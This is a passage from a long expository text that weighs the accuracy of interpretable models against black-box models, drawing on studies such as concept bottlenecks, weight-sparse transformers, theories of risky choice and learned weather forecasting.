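Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the error. Asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive treatment as those in the training data, so rating them as low-risk improved a model's test score. Correcting the asthma term would probably have lowered the AUC slightly. But if the hospital had used the model to send asthma patients home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. The risk defined at the start of this comparison assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and using the model would have broken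 that assumption. With a GAM, doctors can remove or redraw the asthma term, which can make the model better for deciding whom to admit even if it becomes less accurate on the test set.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Matthew Salganik and colleagues organized the Fragile Families Challenge, a large test of how well people's lives can be predicted. The Fragile Families study had followed more than 4,000 US families since the birth of a child, and had recorded 12,942 variables about them by the time the child was nine. In the challenge, 160 teams used these variables to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family was evicted. The teams could train their models on half of the families, and the organizers kept the final test outcomes secret.

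They scored each model by

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of predicting the average).

The best models reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.05 means that the best of the 160 submissions had only about 5 percent less squared error than predicting the average for every family.

The organizers' benchmark was a linear or logistic regression with four inputs: the mother's race, her education and whether she was married, all as of the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome, or something close to it, from age nine. The best submissions, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly better than this benchmark. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes.

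Many teams competed for the best score on hidden data, so weak tuning of the complex models is an unlikely explanation. Label noise is a more plausible explanation, since a parent's layoff may depend on events that no survey at age nine could record. But the training set had only about 2,100 families, fewer than one family for every six variables, and many answers were missing. We can't tell from the challenge how much was unpredictable and how much the teams lacked the data to learn, so a larger model class might gain more from a survey of a million families.

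The benchmark also depended on expert knowledge. A specialist had chosen four useful inputs from nearly 13,000, whereas an algorithm would have had to choose them using a few thousand noisy cases. This gives the simple model a legitimate advantage, because a hospital or a welfare agency can usually ask a specialist too.

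## Comparisons on images and language

The specialist in the Fragile Families Challenge could pick four useful inputs because every column of the survey already had a meaning. Nobody could pick out useful pixels in the same way. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 brightness values, and the 70,000th may belong to a bird's beak in one photograph and to the sky in the next. If the photographer turns the camera slightly, almost every value changes, but the picture still shows the same bird.

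A GAM can learn how the risk of readmission changes with age, but it can't detect a beak from the brightness of individual pixels, because a beak is a pattern of neighboring pixels that can appear anywhere in the picture. Single words mean more than single pixels, but "not" reverses the meaning of the word that follows it, and the meaning of "discharge" depends on the rest of the sentence. An interpretable model of images or text therefore needs features that a person or another model has derived from the raw input. Deep networks have been by far the best at deriving these features, as Rudin also acknowledges.

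The success of deep networks is weaker evidence about interpretability than it seems. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won a contest to recognize 1,000 kinds of object in photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The runner-up used hand-designed features, but it turned each picture into many thousands of numbers and combined several classifiers, so nobody could follow its predictions either. To measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model to be interpretable, researchers have to compare models that differ only in that requirement, using the same pictures and networks of about the same size.

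### Patches and prototypes

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge made such a comparison in 2019. They altered ResNet-50, a standard image network, so that each of its features depended on only a small square of the picture. Their model, BagNet, scores every square separately for each kind of object and then averages the scores. It is an additive model whose inputs are squares of a picture instead of columns of a table, and a map of the scores shows which squares counted toward a label such as "goldfinch".

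With squares 33 pixels wide, about a seventh of the picture's width, BagNet's top five guesses included the right answer for 87.6 percent of ImageNet test pictures. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5 percent, and for the ordinary ResNet-50 it is about 93 percent. The 33-pixel restriction therefore lowers accuracy by around five points, which means about three-quarters more mistakes. A person can see where the evidence came from but not why a square looked like a goldfinch, because a deep network still scores each square.

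Prototype networks are designed to answer that second question. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and colleagues presented in 2019, learns ten typical patches for each class, taken from training pictures. It classifies a new picture by adding up how closely its patches resemble them, so it can show the user a part of the picture, such as the bird's head, beside the training patch it resembles. Chen and colleagues tested it on a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, using six existing networks with and without the prototypes. The prototypes raised accuracy for two networks and lowered it for four. The largest gain was from 75.1 to 78.0 percent, and the largest loss was from 81.5 to 78.0 percent.

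ProtoPNet measures how similar two image patches are by comparing features that a deep network has computed. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that traces of image compression, which people hardly notice, could change which patches ProtoPNet treated as similar. So a user can see that the model matched two patches without knowing what they have in common.

### How a concept bottleneck works

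A concept bottleneck makes a model's intermediate features readable. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the current form in 2020. A network first predicts concepts that people have named and labeled, such as whether a bird has a hooked bill. A second model, usually linear, then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the network gets the bill wrong, an expert can correct that concept, and the prediction updates.

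On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck was 80.1 percent accurate, compared with 82.5 percent for an ordinary network. On X-rays of arthritic knees, where the concepts were clinical signs such as a narrowed joint space, the bottleneck predicted the severity grade slightly better than the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. Radiologists already grade knees by those signs, so restricting the model to them discarded little useful information.

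A concept list that leaves something out puts a limit on accuracy. If two species give the same answers to every question on the list, the second model has to make the same prediction for both. Even with every concept predicted correctly, accuracy can't exceed

Σ max P(c, y),

where the sum runs over all patterns of answers c, and the maximum picks the most common class y for each pattern. If the only concept is "has stripes" and the pictures are half zebras and half tigers, the limit is 50 percent, whatever model follows the concepts.

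De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*. All their models started from the same fixed features, computed by a pretrained network. Besides the birds, they used photographs of 50 kinds of animal and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object.

| Pictures and concepts | Unrestricted network (%) | Concepts, then a linear model (%) | Concepts, then a small network (%) |
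|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 concepts | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 97.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 81.7 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| Birds, 7 groups of concepts | 81.3 | 54.6 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10, over 100 concepts | 87.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |

The bottleneck matched the unrestricted network on animals when it used all 85 concepts, but lost 23 points when it used only nine, such as "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". Replacing the linear model in the final step with a small network recovered almost none of the loss, so the loss came from the missing information rather than the simplicity of the linear model.

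The 13-point gap on birds needs a different explanation, because 112 yes/no answers can distinguish far more than 200 species. The likely cause is mistakes in predicting the concepts, which most affect rules that require many concepts at once. If a network gets each concept right 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 30 concepts in a rule right only 21 percent of the time. One rule-based method that De Santis and colleagues tested reached 95 to 97 percent accuracy on the animals but did no better than guessing on the birds with 112 concepts.

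### Whether the concepts mean what their names suggest

The gap on birds was only 2.4 points in Koh and colleagues' study. The two studies used different networks and trained the bottleneck differently. Koh and colleagues got their best result by training both steps together, which lets the network adjust its concept scores to help the final prediction. A score of 0.74 instead of 0.71 for "hooked bill" can then carry information about something other than the bill. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call this concept leakage and consider it the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labeled concepts. To limit it, De Santis and colleagues trained the final step on the correct concept labels and rounded each predicted yes/no concept to yes or no. The smaller gap in Koh and colleagues' older study may therefore be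 partly due to leakage.

Sinha and Zhang also describe an experiment in which researchers covered the part of a picture that a concept refers to. The bottlenecks still gave values for the hidden concept, presumably based on the rest of the picture. A doctor who reads "narrowed joint space" would want that value to be based on the joint itself.

A correct and readable formula can also be less accurate than a black box if its inputs are estimates. In one test by De Santis and colleagues, models predicted a pendulum's horizontal position from a picture. A search for formulas found the true rule, 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the pendulum's angle. Even when the researchers supplied this rule, the average error was 0.24, compared with 0.14 for the unrestricted network and 3.04 for a linear bottleneck. Since the rule is exact, the error must come from estimating the angle.

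In all these concept bottleneck models, a deep network turns pixels into concepts, and nobody can follow that step. The comparisons therefore measure how much accuracy a model loses when only its last part is made interpretable. Even if the accuracies were equal, that wouldn't show that a fully interpretable model can match a black box on images.

### Side channels

One way to recover the lost accuracy is to let some information bypass the concepts. De Santis and colleagues gave their model several linear formulas and a separate network that selects one for each picture. With nine concepts, using two formulas raised accuracy on the animals from 74.2 to 97.3 percent, almost as high as the unrestricted network's. But the selector uses the whole picture and is a black box, as the researchers acknowledge. If two animals have the same answers for all nine concepts, the selector can separate them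 by choosing a different formula for each.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) treat a similar selector as a side channel, which is any path from the input to the prediction that doesn't pass through the concepts. Other models have a more direct side channel, such as an extra list of unnamed numbers passed to the final step along with the concepts. In De Santis and colleagues' test on the birds with seven groups of concepts, a model of this type reached 77.7 percent, while the plain bottleneck reached 54.6 percent.

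Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel by disabling it. They replace its output with a value that is the same for every picture and count how often the prediction stays the same:

independence score = P[prediction with side channel = prediction without it]

A score of 100 percent means that the concepts alone would have given the same prediction every time. A test on 1,000 pictures estimates the score to within about four percentage points, according to the bound that Debot and Marra use.

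They tested five such models on predicting whether a face looks young, male or attractive from attributes such as gray hair, and on adding two handwritten digits. All the models that they trained for accuracy alone had low scores, even on the addition task, where the two digits are the only concepts needed. The accuracy reported for these models was therefore the accuracy of models that people could not read.

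Debot and Marra then added a penalty for relying on the side channel. On addition, models with a neural network after the concepts could now reach high accuracy while hardly using it. Models with a linear or rule-based final step were either accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. In one of these models, which applies a set of logical rules, the apparent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability came from a poor search for rules, much as CART can miss a good tree. Logical rules can express addition, and when Debot and Marra gave the model rules taken from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of its side channel.

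On the faces, where the listed attributes don't fully determine the answer, the penalty lowered accuracy, though the loss could be small. For a model with a linear final step, the most accurate version with the penalty was right 84.75 percent of the time, and the most accurate version without it was right 84.94 percent of the time. When predicting "young", most of the large weights in the penalized version belonged to named attributes, while many of the largest weights in the other version belonged to unnamed numbers. A stronger penalty can lower accuracy by more than this comparison of the most accurate versions shows.

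### Counting words

The oldest readable language models are n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting. To continue "the patient was", a four-gram model looks up how often each word followed those three in its training text. Anyone can check a prediction against the counts, although the full table of counts is too long for a person to read.

Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per word. A perplexity of 100 means the same uncertainty as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

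Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed in 2003 that a neural network could outperform n-gram models. On a collection of English texts with 800,000 training words, their network had a perplexity of 276, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. Averaging the network's predictions with those of a three-word model lowered the perplexity to 252.

The network used only the four preceding words. A table with a separate entry for every four-word context can hold any prediction for any context, so its model class contains the network's. The black box therefore won with the smaller class, contrary to what the argument from size would suggest. A vocabulary of about 16,000 words allows some 7 × 10^16 contexts, and almost none of them occur in 800,000 words of text. When a context is missing, n-gram models fall back on shorter ones. A network represents similar words by similar numbers, so training on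 a sentence about a nurse also improves its predictions about a doctor.

Later networks had a larger advantage. On a benchmark of about a billion words, a five-gram model with 1.76 billion parameters had a perplexity of 67.6. In 2016, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues reached 30.0 with a network of 1.04 billion parameters. This comparison is less controlled because the network could also use words from further back in the sentence.

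Longer contexts and more text help n-gram models too, but not enough to match neural models. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built an n-gram model from five trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). It predicted each token from the longest preceding context that occurred anywhere in the collection. Its best guess was right 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a five-gram model. It was most useful as a supplement, since mixing its predictions with those of neural models lowered the neural models' perplexity.

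The gap can be smaller when the task has a definite answer. In 2012 Sida Wang and Christopher Manning classified film reviews as favorable or unfavorable with a linear model of words and word pairs, which was right 91.2 percent of the time. XLNet, a large pretrained network, was right 96.2 percent of the time in 2019. It made fewer than half as many mistakes, but it had also learned from billions of words of other text.

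De Santis and colleagues included one text task in their controlled comparison, a set of arithmetic word problems. The concepts were the numbers in each problem, and a selector chose among formulas for combining them. An unrestricted network had an average error of 0.79, while a bottleneck with one linear formula had an average error of 5.43. When the researchers supplied the four true formulas, the bottleneck's error fell to 1.00. Most of its original error therefore came from lacking the right formulas, and most of the rest must come from extracting the wrong numbers or selecting the wrong formula for a problem.

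### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Another approach is to restrict the network itself, as in the sparse language models mentioned earlier. An ordinary transformer connects nearly everything in one layer to nearly everything in the next, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse models on Python code. Networks with most weights at zero are a subset of the ordinary networks of the same shape.

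After each training step, their method keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and gradually falls, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. One part, a bigram table that scores every pair of successive tokens, stays dense. The researchers consider this table easy to understand, and including it means the sparse weights don't have to learn the same pair scores.

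To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. They required an average loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They call this part a circuit and measure its size by counting its nonzero weights.

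Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. Freezing everything outside the circuit preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are unrelated to this task.

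Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and the model did make that mistake. Correctly predicting a failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than giving a plausible explanation of a diagram. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

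The evidence for readability is still narrow. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They acknowledge that a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. More complicated tasks also involved units that served several purposes.

### What the sparse models gave up

At a given size, the sparser models were less capable but had smaller circuits. Only the number of zero weights changed, so this controlled comparison of trained models shows a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

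With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a wider network predicted better and had smaller circuits. A wider network has more places to put the same number of weights, so its model class is larger, and enlarging the class here improved both accuracy and interpretability. The argument from size is wrong to assume that a more readable class must be smaller, because a limit on the number of connections can make a very large class easier to read than a smaller one without that limit.

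Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of this is due to the training method, which leaves many units unused, and Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement. Still, they think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

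A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether people can understand a sparse model one weight at a time. It examined one of Gao and colleagues' models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had their own explanations, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. This supports the claim that sparsity makes networks more readable, though it doesn't yet explain how thousands of weights work together.

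### Language models designed to be interpretable

The Backpack, a language model that John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives every word several fixed lists of numbers that tend to match its different senses. It makes predictions from a weighted sum of these lists for the words so far, so a user can inspect or change a sense and know how the sum will change. A Backpack predicted text as well as an ordinary transformer but was more than a third larger, with 170 million adjustable numbers compared with 124 million. An ordinary transformer inside the Backpack still sets the weights in the sum, so part of the model remains a black box, as in the image bottlenecks.

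Chung-En Sun and colleagues built text models with concept bottlenecks. They reported in 2025 that these models scored within about one percentage point of a network without the bottleneck on four standard classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. Classification needs far fewer concepts than writing does, so we can't assume the result holds for a model that has to choose every next word.

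In February 2026 the startup Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters that passes much of its computation through concepts. People labeled some of these concepts in advance with the help of other models, and the model learned the rest during training. Another component, a side channel in Debot and Marra's sense, carries whatever the concepts miss. The company says the model performs about as well as others trained on several times as much text, and that most of each prediction comes from the concepts.

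These are the developer's own claims, and comparisons with other companies' models don't isolate the effect of the restriction, because the training text and methods also differ. To test the claims independently, researchers would train the same network on the same text with and without the concepts, then disable the side channel to measure how much performance remains. They would also have to check whether people can understand the concepts that nobody labeled.

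### The strongest models

The strongest language models are all unrestricted transformers or close relatives. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, correctly answered about 94 percent of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Guessing gets 25 percent.

Gao and colleagues did not run their sparse models on tests of this kind. The models would fail, because most handle at most 256 tokens of Python code at a time and they are tiny by current standards. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same code, would fail too, so only the controlled comparisons can show how much the restriction reduces performance.

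In the near term, Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They aim no higher mainly because of cost, but they also think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, more computing would not make an interpretable model as good as the best black box. Nobody has yet trained a sparse model large enough to test this.

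## Scientific theories compared with unrestricted models

A scientific theory that makes numerical predictions is a restricted model class. Researchers can drop its assumptions one at a time and measure how much the predictions improve. This tests the argument from size more directly than most benchmarks do, because each new class can contain the previous one and the data stay the same.

### Loosening a theory of choice

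In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues did this for choices between gambles. One gamble might pay $10 for certain and the other $25 with a probability of one half. People on an online work platform made choices for 9,831 such pairs, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each gamble.

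The simplest theory is that people compare average payoffs, Σ x·p, where x is a payoff and p its probability. Each of the following classes contains the one before it:

- Expected utility: people may value money along any curve u, so a gamble is worth Σ u(x)·p.
- Prospect theory: people may also distort probabilities along a curve w, so a gamble is worth Σ u(x)·w(p).
- Value-based theories: payoffs and probabilities may combine in any way, but the value of one gamble can't depend on the other.
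- Context-dependent theories: the choice may depend in any way on everything about both gambles.

Theorists usually specify each curve with a short formula. Peterson and colleagues instead used neural networks to learn the curves, so they compared whole classes rather than particular formulas. The last class is an unconstrained network. They scored each model on pairs held out of its training data, counting a prediction as correct if it matched the majority's choice.

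| Model class | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41 |
| Prospect theory | 82.33 |
| Context-dependent (unconstrained network) | 84.81 |

The researchers ranked all the classes by squared error. Going from expected utility to prospect theory reduced the error least, going from prospect theory to value-based theories reduced it more, and letting the two gambles affect each other reduced it most. With all the data, the larger class predicted better at each of these steps. In total, the share of pairs predicted correctly rose 3.4 percentage points over expected utility.

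Enlarging the model class didn't always improve performance. The researchers also tested versions of prospect theory in which the curves for money and probability could change from one pair of gambles to the next. Letting the money curve depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped very little, but letting it depend on the payoffs of both gambles helped markedly. Letting both curves depend on all the information about both gambles brought no further improvement, probably because that model had about twice as many adjustable parameters as the unconstrained network.

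### How the ranking changed with more data

Researchers' hand-made theories tended to beat the neural networks when there was only as much data as earlier experiments had provided. With more data, the order reversed, as in the regression example with 5 and 50 inputs. The leading hand-made model was BEAST, which combines a gamble's average payoff with several kinds of simulated draws from the gambles. It outperformed every other model on small samples but fell behind the unconstrained network on large ones.

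Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report similar results from an open competition with little training data. Teams trained on 210 choice problems and predicted people's choices in 60 new ones. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioral theory, and it came 16th. The best entry without machine learning, which was based on BEAST, came second and was not significantly worse than the winner.

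The winner combined the two approaches, using boosted trees whose inputs included BEAST's predictions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. So when data were scarce, a theory that people could follow was almost as accurate as the best black box and made nearly the same predictions.

### Recovering a readable theory

Peterson and colleagues then used the unconstrained network to improve the theory. They looked for pairs of gambles on which the network predicted choices much better than the classical theories did. In many of these pairs, every payoff of one gamble was better than every payoff of the other, or the choice was between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. This suggested that people use different strategies for different problems.

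A new model, the mixture of theories, has two curves for valuing money and two for weighting probabilities. One money curve weights gains and losses equally, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other exaggerates small probabilities. For each pair of gambles, the model blends the two money curves and blends the two probability curves. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model doesn't use the curves and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose that gamble.

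The mixture was right on 84.15 percent of pairs, against 84.81 for the unconstrained network. Its squared error was slightly lower than the network's, and it needed less data. It also predicted better than the larger class that contains it, in which both curves can depend on everything. A restriction based on findings from the network therefore improved the trained model.

The mixture is only partly readable, however. Anyone can plot the four curves, but two neural networks determine the blend, much like the selector in some concept bottlenecks. Peterson and colleagues identified the features, such as the largest and smallest payoffs, that best predicted the choice of money curve, but these only approximately describe what the networks compute.

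### Later findings on the same choices

Peterson and colleagues used the unconstrained network to estimate how well any theory could predict. Later results suggest that better predictions are possible. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) retrained the network and other models on the online choices. The network's squared error on unseen pairs was 0.0133, or a typical error of 11.5 percentage points in the predicted share. A support vector machine with extra inputs drawn from psychology had a squared error of 0.0100, or 10 points.

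One of those extra inputs was the probability that one gamble pays more than the other. Anyone can calculate it from the payoffs and probabilities, so it gives the model no new information. An unconstrained network could have learned to calculate it, but even with thousands of pairs, training did not find a model as good as the one with the extra inputs.

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, 2019) proposed another way to use theory, by training a network on a theory's predictions before training it on real choices. When Thomas and colleagues did this with BEAST's predictions, the error of Bourgin's network fell from 0.0130 to 0.0100, but Peterson and colleagues' network did not improve.

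Plonsky and colleagues report that the winner of the 2018 competition, now called BEAST-GB, also outperforms deep learning models on large data sets. The journal version of their study, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concludes that theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful. But these models are all black boxes combined with a theory, so they show that restricting or guiding a large model class is useful, not that an interpretable class is accurate.

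Thomas and colleagues also found that the online participants behaved differently from people in a laboratory. When one gamble was clearly better, meaning it was at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, between 84 and 100 percent of laboratory participants usually chose it, compared with 62 to 97 percent online. The researchers could explain more than half of the difference between the two data sets by assuming that 28 percent of the online participants guessed and the rest chose less consistently.

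Some of what the unconstrained network learned may therefore reflect inattentive participants rather than how people value gambles. On the laboratory choices, the network trained on the online choices had a squared error of 0.0201, about twice BEAST's 0.0098. BEAST had an advantage there because its developers had fitted it to that experiment. It did much worse than the network on the online choices.

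### How complete a theory is

Prediction errors alone don't show how much a better theory could gain, because people give different answers to the same question. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, deal with this by measuring completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures:

completeness = (e₀ − e_theory) / (e₀ − e_best)

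Here e₀ is the error of a naive rule and e_best is the lowest error that any model could achieve with the same inputs. David Hand's measure of predictive power has the same form but uses a complex model's error in place of e_best.

In one of their examples, 179 students in Zurich looked at 50 lotteries, each with two possible prizes, and gave the sure amount of money they considered just as good as each lottery. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payoff. To estimate e_best, Fudenberg and colleagues used a look-up table that predicts the average answer other participants gave for the same lottery. The table can represent any function of the prizes and probabilities in the data, so its class is unrestricted.

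The squared errors were 103.81 for the naive rule, 67.38 for prospect theory and 65.58 for the table. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore

(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 ≈ 95 percent.

Replacing prospect theory with the largest possible class would reduce squared error by less than 3 percent. This is strong evidence against the margin claim for these lotteries. Prospect theory can also predict the value of a 51st lottery, which the table cannot do.

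Completeness varies widely between tasks. When people tried to write down random sequences of coin flips, the best theory captured only 24 percent of the predictable variation in their next choice, so a larger model class could do much better on that task.

### Whether a theory would fit anything

A theory may have high completeness because it describes how people behave, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behavior. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, distinguish between these explanations by fitting the theory to random data.

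For the lotteries with gains, they generated 100 sets of made-up valuations. Each valuation had to lie between the two prizes, and a lottery with better prizes and better odds could not have a lower value. They fitted prospect theory to each set and divided its error by that of the naive rule. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness. A restrictiveness of 0 means the theory fits every set perfectly, and 1 means it never improves on the naive rule.

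Prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.29, so on average it captured 71 percent of the variation in random data, compared with 95 percent in the real answers. It has only three adjustable parameters in this test, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility.

The researchers also studied how people play simple games in which each player picks one of three actions. The most successful simple theory, logit level-1, assumes that people choose as if their opponent picks at random. It predicts that the share of people choosing action a is proportional to e^(λu(a)), where u(a) is the action's average payoff against such an opponent and λ is the only adjustable number. Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that some players think further ahead than others.

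| Theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Valuing lotteries** | | |
| Expected utility | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, money curve and simpler probability curve | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Prospect theory, probability curve only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, both curves in full | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| **Playing games** | | |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Logit level-1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
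| Cognitive hierarchy with logit choices | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Logit level-1 captured 73 percent of the predictable variation in real play but only 7 percent on average in random data. None of the three game theories captured more than 28 percent in any simulated data set. Logit level-1's success must therefore come from a regularity in how people play. Prospect theory predicts behavior in its own task better than logit level-1 does in games, but its good fit is weaker evidence that the theory is right, because it would have fitted most other behavior fairly well too.

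The table also shows that flexibility and performance are only loosely related. Going from expected utility to a probability curve raised completeness from 0.18 to 0.91. Adding a money curve to that probability curve made the theory much more flexible but raised completeness by only 0.04. Of the two versions of prospect theory with two adjustable numbers, the more restrictive one was also more complete. The difference was clearer in lotteries with losses, where the more restrictive version had a completeness of 0.85 and the other had 0.65.

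An older measure by the economist Reinhard Selten is the share of possible data sets that a theory can explain exactly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes two models that each allow half of all possible patterns, although only one captures a clear regularity. Both models get the same score on Selten's measure, and the number of solutions in a class is uninformative for the same reason.

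Researchers can restrict a theory further by using parameter values from earlier studies. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, scored theories with such values instead of fitting them to the new answers. On the Zurich lotteries, the formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behavior, but the published parameter values ruled out most of what the formulas allowed. With those values, prospect theory reached 66 percent of the completeness it had when fitted. This tight restriction reduced accuracy but allowed predictions before anyone had collected new data.

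### Formulas and programs found by search

A hand-made theory may perform worse than a network because nobody has thought of a better theory. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes hand-made models as falling short even in their own narrow domains. Searching automatically for readable models makes the comparison fairer, and so far the results depend on the task.

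*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) searched for formulas that fit Peterson and colleagues' gambles. A formula of the prospect-theory type correctly predicted 82.4 percent of majority choices, and the network version of prospect theory predicted 82.33 percent. The two are tied if both figures are for unseen pairs, but the formula is still about 2.4 points behind the unconstrained network.

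On a different task, in which people compare options with several attributes, a readable model seems to predict choices as well as an unrestricted one. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) used a large model of human behavior to find where a simple theory went wrong, and a language model to revise the theory. The resulting models predicted choices at the noise ceiling, the best score possible given the randomness in people's answers. If the ceiling estimate is right, no network could do noticeably better with the same inputs.

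Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues adapted FunSearch in 2025 to write short programs that predict how people, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards. For each species, the programs outperformed the best existing hand-made model.

Formulas have also done well on physical data. Arthur Grundner and colleagues reported in 2024 that an equation with 11 adjustable numbers predicted cloud cover in detailed climate simulations with an R² of 0.94, about as well as neural networks. The equation adapted to a data set based on real observations better than the other models they tested.

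A formula can also be worse than a network on familiar cases and better on unfamiliar ones. In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict how densely matter clusters around clumps of dark matter, then searched for a formula that reproduced what the network had learned. On data like the training data, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On data outside the training range, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

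### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting allows a similar comparison on a much larger scale. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move according to known laws. It uses approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid. A learned model trains on decades of past weather, and most learned models are not built to obey those laws.

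Learned models now forecast the weather better on average than physics-based ones. In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their network, GraphCast, with the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. On a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, its typical error was about 7 to 14 percent lower. The Centre began running a learned model alongside its physics-based one in 2025.

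The ranking is different for record-breaking weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Centre's physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind more accurately than GraphCast and two other learned models at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more. A test limited to days when a record fell favors models that predict records too often, but the learned models predicted too few, which suggests that their weakness is real.

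Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested a possible cause by removing all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from a network's training data. The network then underestimated the strongest storms. When they removed these storms from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. So a network can apply what it has learned to new places, but less well to intensities absent from its training data, whereas the laws of physics still hold in a heat wave hotter than any on record.

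Known laws constrain a physics-based model, but they don't make it simple. The Centre's high-resolution forecast has used about 900 million grid points. Each number represents something physical, such as temperature or wind speed, but nobody could work through the calculation. Gambhir and colleagues point out that models built from first principles are often complex and hard to interpret, and that even a fully detailed simulation may not explain large-scale results such as the shapes of galaxies. The physics-based model's advantage on records is therefore evidence for building known laws into a model, not for limiting it to what a person can follow.
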